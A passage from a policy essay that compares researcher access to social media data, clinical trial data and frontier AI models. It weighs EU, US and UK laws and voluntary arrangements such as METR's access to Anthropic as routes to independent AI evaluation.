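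The objection fails for anything researchers can't learn by prompting a model. Burnat and Davidson cite Casper and colleagues (2024), who found that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A paying customer can't get a model before its release, a version without safeguards, the developer's monitoring records or data on what other customers do. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, found that AI companies let researchers test their products for harmful uses but shared no data on how people used them. A researcher could show that a chatbot gave wrong answers about voting, but not how many voters had asked it. Twitter's API had the opposite gap, since researchers could see what people posted but not how the algorithm treated those posts.

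Another objection is that researchers can freely study open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. This is true of those models. A researcher can examine a model's internals and retrain it, and nobody can revoke a copy she already has. Social media has nothing comparable, since even X's published ranking code came without the data needed to run it as X does.

Open models are very useful for developing tests, but they can't show whether a closed model is dangerous or whether its developer monitors it properly. Their real-world use is also harder to study. Nicholas notes that an open model may have no central organisation to monitor its use, so there may be nobody to ask for the data.

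Developers may also want outside testing because their own safety claims are hard to believe. Anthropic had good reason to invite METR in September 2026, when people were alarmed about what AI agents had done. But Meta also wanted credibility in 2020, and it has not repeated the election study. Companies may want outside scrutiny most after a scandal, and less as public attention fades. A developer with worse practices also has less to gain from inviting evaluators, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which includes outside testing.

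The best objection to the comparison is that sharing social media data mainly risks exposing users, while sharing a frontier model mainly risks theft or misuse. A researcher can remove names from a dataset, but there is no equivalent way to make a model's weights safe to share. A helpful-only version could assist an attack while the evaluator is still testing it.

This is a good reason to admit fewer people and control them more tightly than a platform would need to, but a weaker reason to admit nobody. Evaluators can work in a clean room, sending tests in and taking only results out, while the developer logs every prompt. This arrangement suits models better than social media data, because much of an evaluator's work is asking questions, whereas social scientists often need to read posts closely and combine them with other data. Many of the records evaluators need, such as test results and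 monitoring logs, wouldn't let a thief run the model. If they ask for chat logs, users' privacy becomes the main concern again. Nicholas adds that competitors could use leaked logs to copy a product cheaply.

### Lessons from clinical trials

Drug companies once objected to sharing clinical trial data for the same reasons social media companies give, that it would harm privacy and discourage innovation. Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024), in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, argue that experience has largely answered both objections. The US National Institutes of Health runs BioLINCC, a database of individual patients' records. Applicants submit a research plan and sign a contract that forbids them to identify patients or pass the data on. Researchers published more than 250 articles using data they had obtained by May 2016, and nobody has reported any misuse.

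Canada's drug regulator goes further and gives selected researchers access to companies' trade secrets. In 2016 the researcher Peter Doshi used this route to seek unpublished data on Tamiflu and human papillomavirus vaccines. Canada's Federal Court upheld his access and his right to publish his analysis. This is a useful precedent for AI, where a developer can call almost any internal record a trade secret. The case shows that a regulator can let a researcher read secret evidence and publish conclusions from it without publishing the evidence.

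Morten and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict which research will prove useful. Years after regulators approved the painkiller OxyContin, academics used Canadian data to show that the regulators had never evaluated its risks of misuse and addiction. AI evaluators may need similar freedom, because a law that made them name the dangerous capability they expected to find would exclude those nobody had thought of.

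A law also needs institutions to carry it out. NIH and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) store the data, check it and fund people to use it. The first year of Article 40(4) supports this, since the coordinators approved nobody even though the law was in force. Outsiders can also help with enforcement. A group at Oxford publishes a list of which trials have met their legal duty to report results, and even a little public shaming seems to improve compliance. A similar list could show which AI developers have refused evaluators.

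Morten and colleagues want different rules for individual records, summary figures and metadata, which describes how the data was produced. In AI, these would roughly correspond to chat logs, totals such as the number of conversations about self-harm, and notes on how the developer ran a test. Only the chat logs raise serious privacy problems. The scheme doesn't cover the model itself, because researchers have to run a model rather than read it like a dataset.

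Regulators also have more leverage over drug companies than over AI developers. A company needs approval to sell a drug, and NIH can demand data in return for a grant. An AI developer can usually release a model without approval or a grant, so an access law would have to rely on fines or court orders.

The flawed right to data in Article 40(12) was better than none, although it took years to produce results. It lets companies screen applicants, and X abused that power. But it also enabled Democracy Reporting International to win access to data in court, and it led X to promise to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape. Morten and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that laws do more harm than good if companies still control who gets access or who pays.

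### Proposals in the United States and the United Kingdom

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy have tried for several years to pass, would divide the vetting between two agencies. The National Science Foundation would judge a project's scientific merit, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set the privacy and security rules. The platform could appeal if it couldn't provide the data, if providing it would seriously endanger security or users' privacy, or if the safeguards were too weak.

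The bill also limits when a platform can cut off an approved researcher. The platform must reasonably believe that she has violated the safeguards, and it must tell the FTC, which checks whether she did. METR has no such protection at Anthropic. This protection would be worth copying for AI, though a developer that suspects theft should be able to suspend access at once and justify it afterwards.

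Other parts of the 2023 text are poor models. The FTC would review every analysis before publication for personal information and trade secrets, and researchers couldn't challenge a rejected application in court. The FTC has since investigated Media Matters, a critic of X, so researchers would have reason to worry about giving it this power.

Senators Coons and Cassidy introduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would require platforms to publish real-time data about viral content, according to *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). This would restore some of what CrowdTangle offered, and its founder, Brandon Silverman, supports the bill.

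The bill would do little for AI evaluators. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, it covers services with at least 50 million monthly US users that mainly carry user-created content and adverts. ChatGPT has a large audience, but people mostly use it to talk to a model, not to each other. A separate amendment that Coons drafted in the U.S. Senate would stop platforms from suing people who collect public data in the public interest, but it defines platforms in a similar way and wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

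British proposals are at an earlier stage. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the UK power to create a system of researcher access for online safety, without deciding what it should look like. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up a taskforce to advise on this. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the taskforce's September report, which recommends clearer guidance on scraping, better tools for data donation and a new intermediary, created by law, between researchers and platforms. The intermediary could approve researchers and manage secure access.

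Boutopoulou, who led the writing of the report, says in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that no single route can meet every need. Researchers can scrape public data, individuals can donate data they can see, and the intermediary could provide data that only the company holds. She expects the intermediary to take longest, and wants the government to improve the other routes in the meantime, followed by a legal safe harbour for scraping.

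The taskforce had also proposed a secure repository for the most sensitive data (Smart Data Research UK, *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee*, 2026). A similar repository for frontier models would be risky, because every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes an alternative in which an intermediary approves a request and then notifies the company, which must provide access itself. This would suit AI much better, because the model could stay with the developer.

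### What a law for AI could copy

The most valuable feature of Article 40(4) is that the company doesn't choose the researcher. An independent body could likewise decide who is qualified to test a frontier model. That body would need technical help. Under the European Commission's delegated act, coordinators can consult experts who declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants. Such experts may be hard to find in AI safety, where METR has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies. Enforcing the rule strictly might leave regulators with few experts who understand the models.

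A law could also limit the grounds for refusal, as the DSA does. Developers would cite security in response to almost every request, so the regulator would have to weigh each claim, as the EU's coordinators must. OpenAI could probably justify withholding its weights, but it would have more trouble refusing a supervised session in its own offices.

Publishing AI evaluations needs more care than publishing social media research, because some findings could help an attacker or speed up a competitor. Anthropic gave the second reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment. The regulator, rather than the developer, could decide what to remove, and the evaluator could then say what kind of evidence was missing. The regulator would need to be more independent than the FTC has been in its dispute with Media Matters.

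People who test public models on their own accounts need protection from both lawsuits and bans. The American proposals mostly cover lawsuits. Scott and colleagues also suggest a legal fund for researchers, which they price at $75,000 to $200,000. This would help someone answer a threatening letter, but it wouldn't last long against a company like X, which Media Matters says it has spent millions fighting.

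### How the EU timetable would work for a new model

Article 40(4) gives access to data, so a law for AI would have to add the right to run tests. It would also have to give access faster. If the EU procedure had covered model testing in August 2025, and a researcher had applied to test GPT-5 on 7 August, the day OpenAI released it, the coordinator would have had 80 working days, until about 27 November, to process the application. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, before that deadline.

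If OpenAI had objected on the last possible day and the coordinator had taken the full 15 days to answer, the decision would have come around 27 December, after GPT-5.2's release on 11 December. Mediation could have taken another 65 working days, until late March 2026. The researcher would then have waited about 33 weeks to test GPT-5, and OpenAI had released two successors in the first 18. Either side can end mediation early, but the coordinator can also extend the first stage. Even without an objection, the 16-week first stage would have been longer than the 14 weeks between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

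A test after release can still be useful, because successive models may share weaknesses and a developer's procedures change more slowly than its products. But it can't influence the decision to release the model. It would also miss the period of internal use that worries Apollo, since outsiders can't apply to test a model they don't know exists.

The regulator could solve much of this by vetting evaluators before there is a model to test. The 2023 American bill is a partial precedent, because it would let groups of researchers apply for a series of projects. An AI law could require developers to notify the regulator when they begin using a new model internally, and to admit approved evaluators within, say, ten working days. If a developer objected on security grounds, the evaluators could start in a clean room while the regulator decided. The regulator would have to trust evaluators to run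 tests it hadn't reviewed, so it should probably approve only a few evaluators at first.

Whether the law applies to a model should also depend on what the model can do, not on how many people use it. The law should fund evaluators' work, since few universities could afford the staff and computing power, and evaluators who depend on developers' money are easier to pressure.

### The case for leaving access voluntary

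Voluntary access has recently come much faster than access required by law. METR began to receive employee-like access within weeks of Anthropic's promise, while the EU's coordinators approved nobody in the first ten months of their procedure. A law for AI could be equally slow, and developers might wait for its procedures instead of making their own agreements.

Voluntary access can also go deeper than compelled access, as METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff suggest. A regulator could order interviews, but it can't easily make staff helpful. Meta's researchers reportedly volunteered little even in the 2020 study, which the company had agreed to. Staff acting only under an order might volunteer even less.

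Medicine offers an encouraging example. Yale University's Open Data Access project (YODA) persuaded Johnson & Johnson to share data from 200 trials between 2014 and 2018. Researchers used the data in at least a dozen publications, including one that criticised exaggerated claims about schizophrenia drugs. The company got good publicity and saw the findings before publication. It shared the data voluntarily, but Yale decided who received it. AI developers could set up something similar now.

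A law might also require tests that soon become useless, because evaluators' methods are still unsettled. Governments could misuse their access or leak what they learn. These are good arguments against a detailed law and against copying the DSA uncritically.

The case against any legal right of access is weaker. Johnson & Johnson shared its data in an industry that already had to publish some trial results, and Morten and colleagues conclude that voluntary sharing works best as a supplement to compulsory sharing. NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* compares access to 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil. Brazil, which has no dedicated law, consistently had the least access. The UK seemed to benefit from the EU's rules, although companies often failed to follow them even in the EU. The three places differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the law caused the differences in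 access.

The main weakness of voluntary access is that the company can withdraw it. Twitter's academic API was generous until a new owner needed to cut costs, and no agreement stopped him from ending it. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a few approved evaluators for each of the most capable models, and leave developers free to offer more. Some might then offer only the minimum, but Johnson & Johnson's example suggests that others would go beyond it, particularly if an independent body handled the requests.
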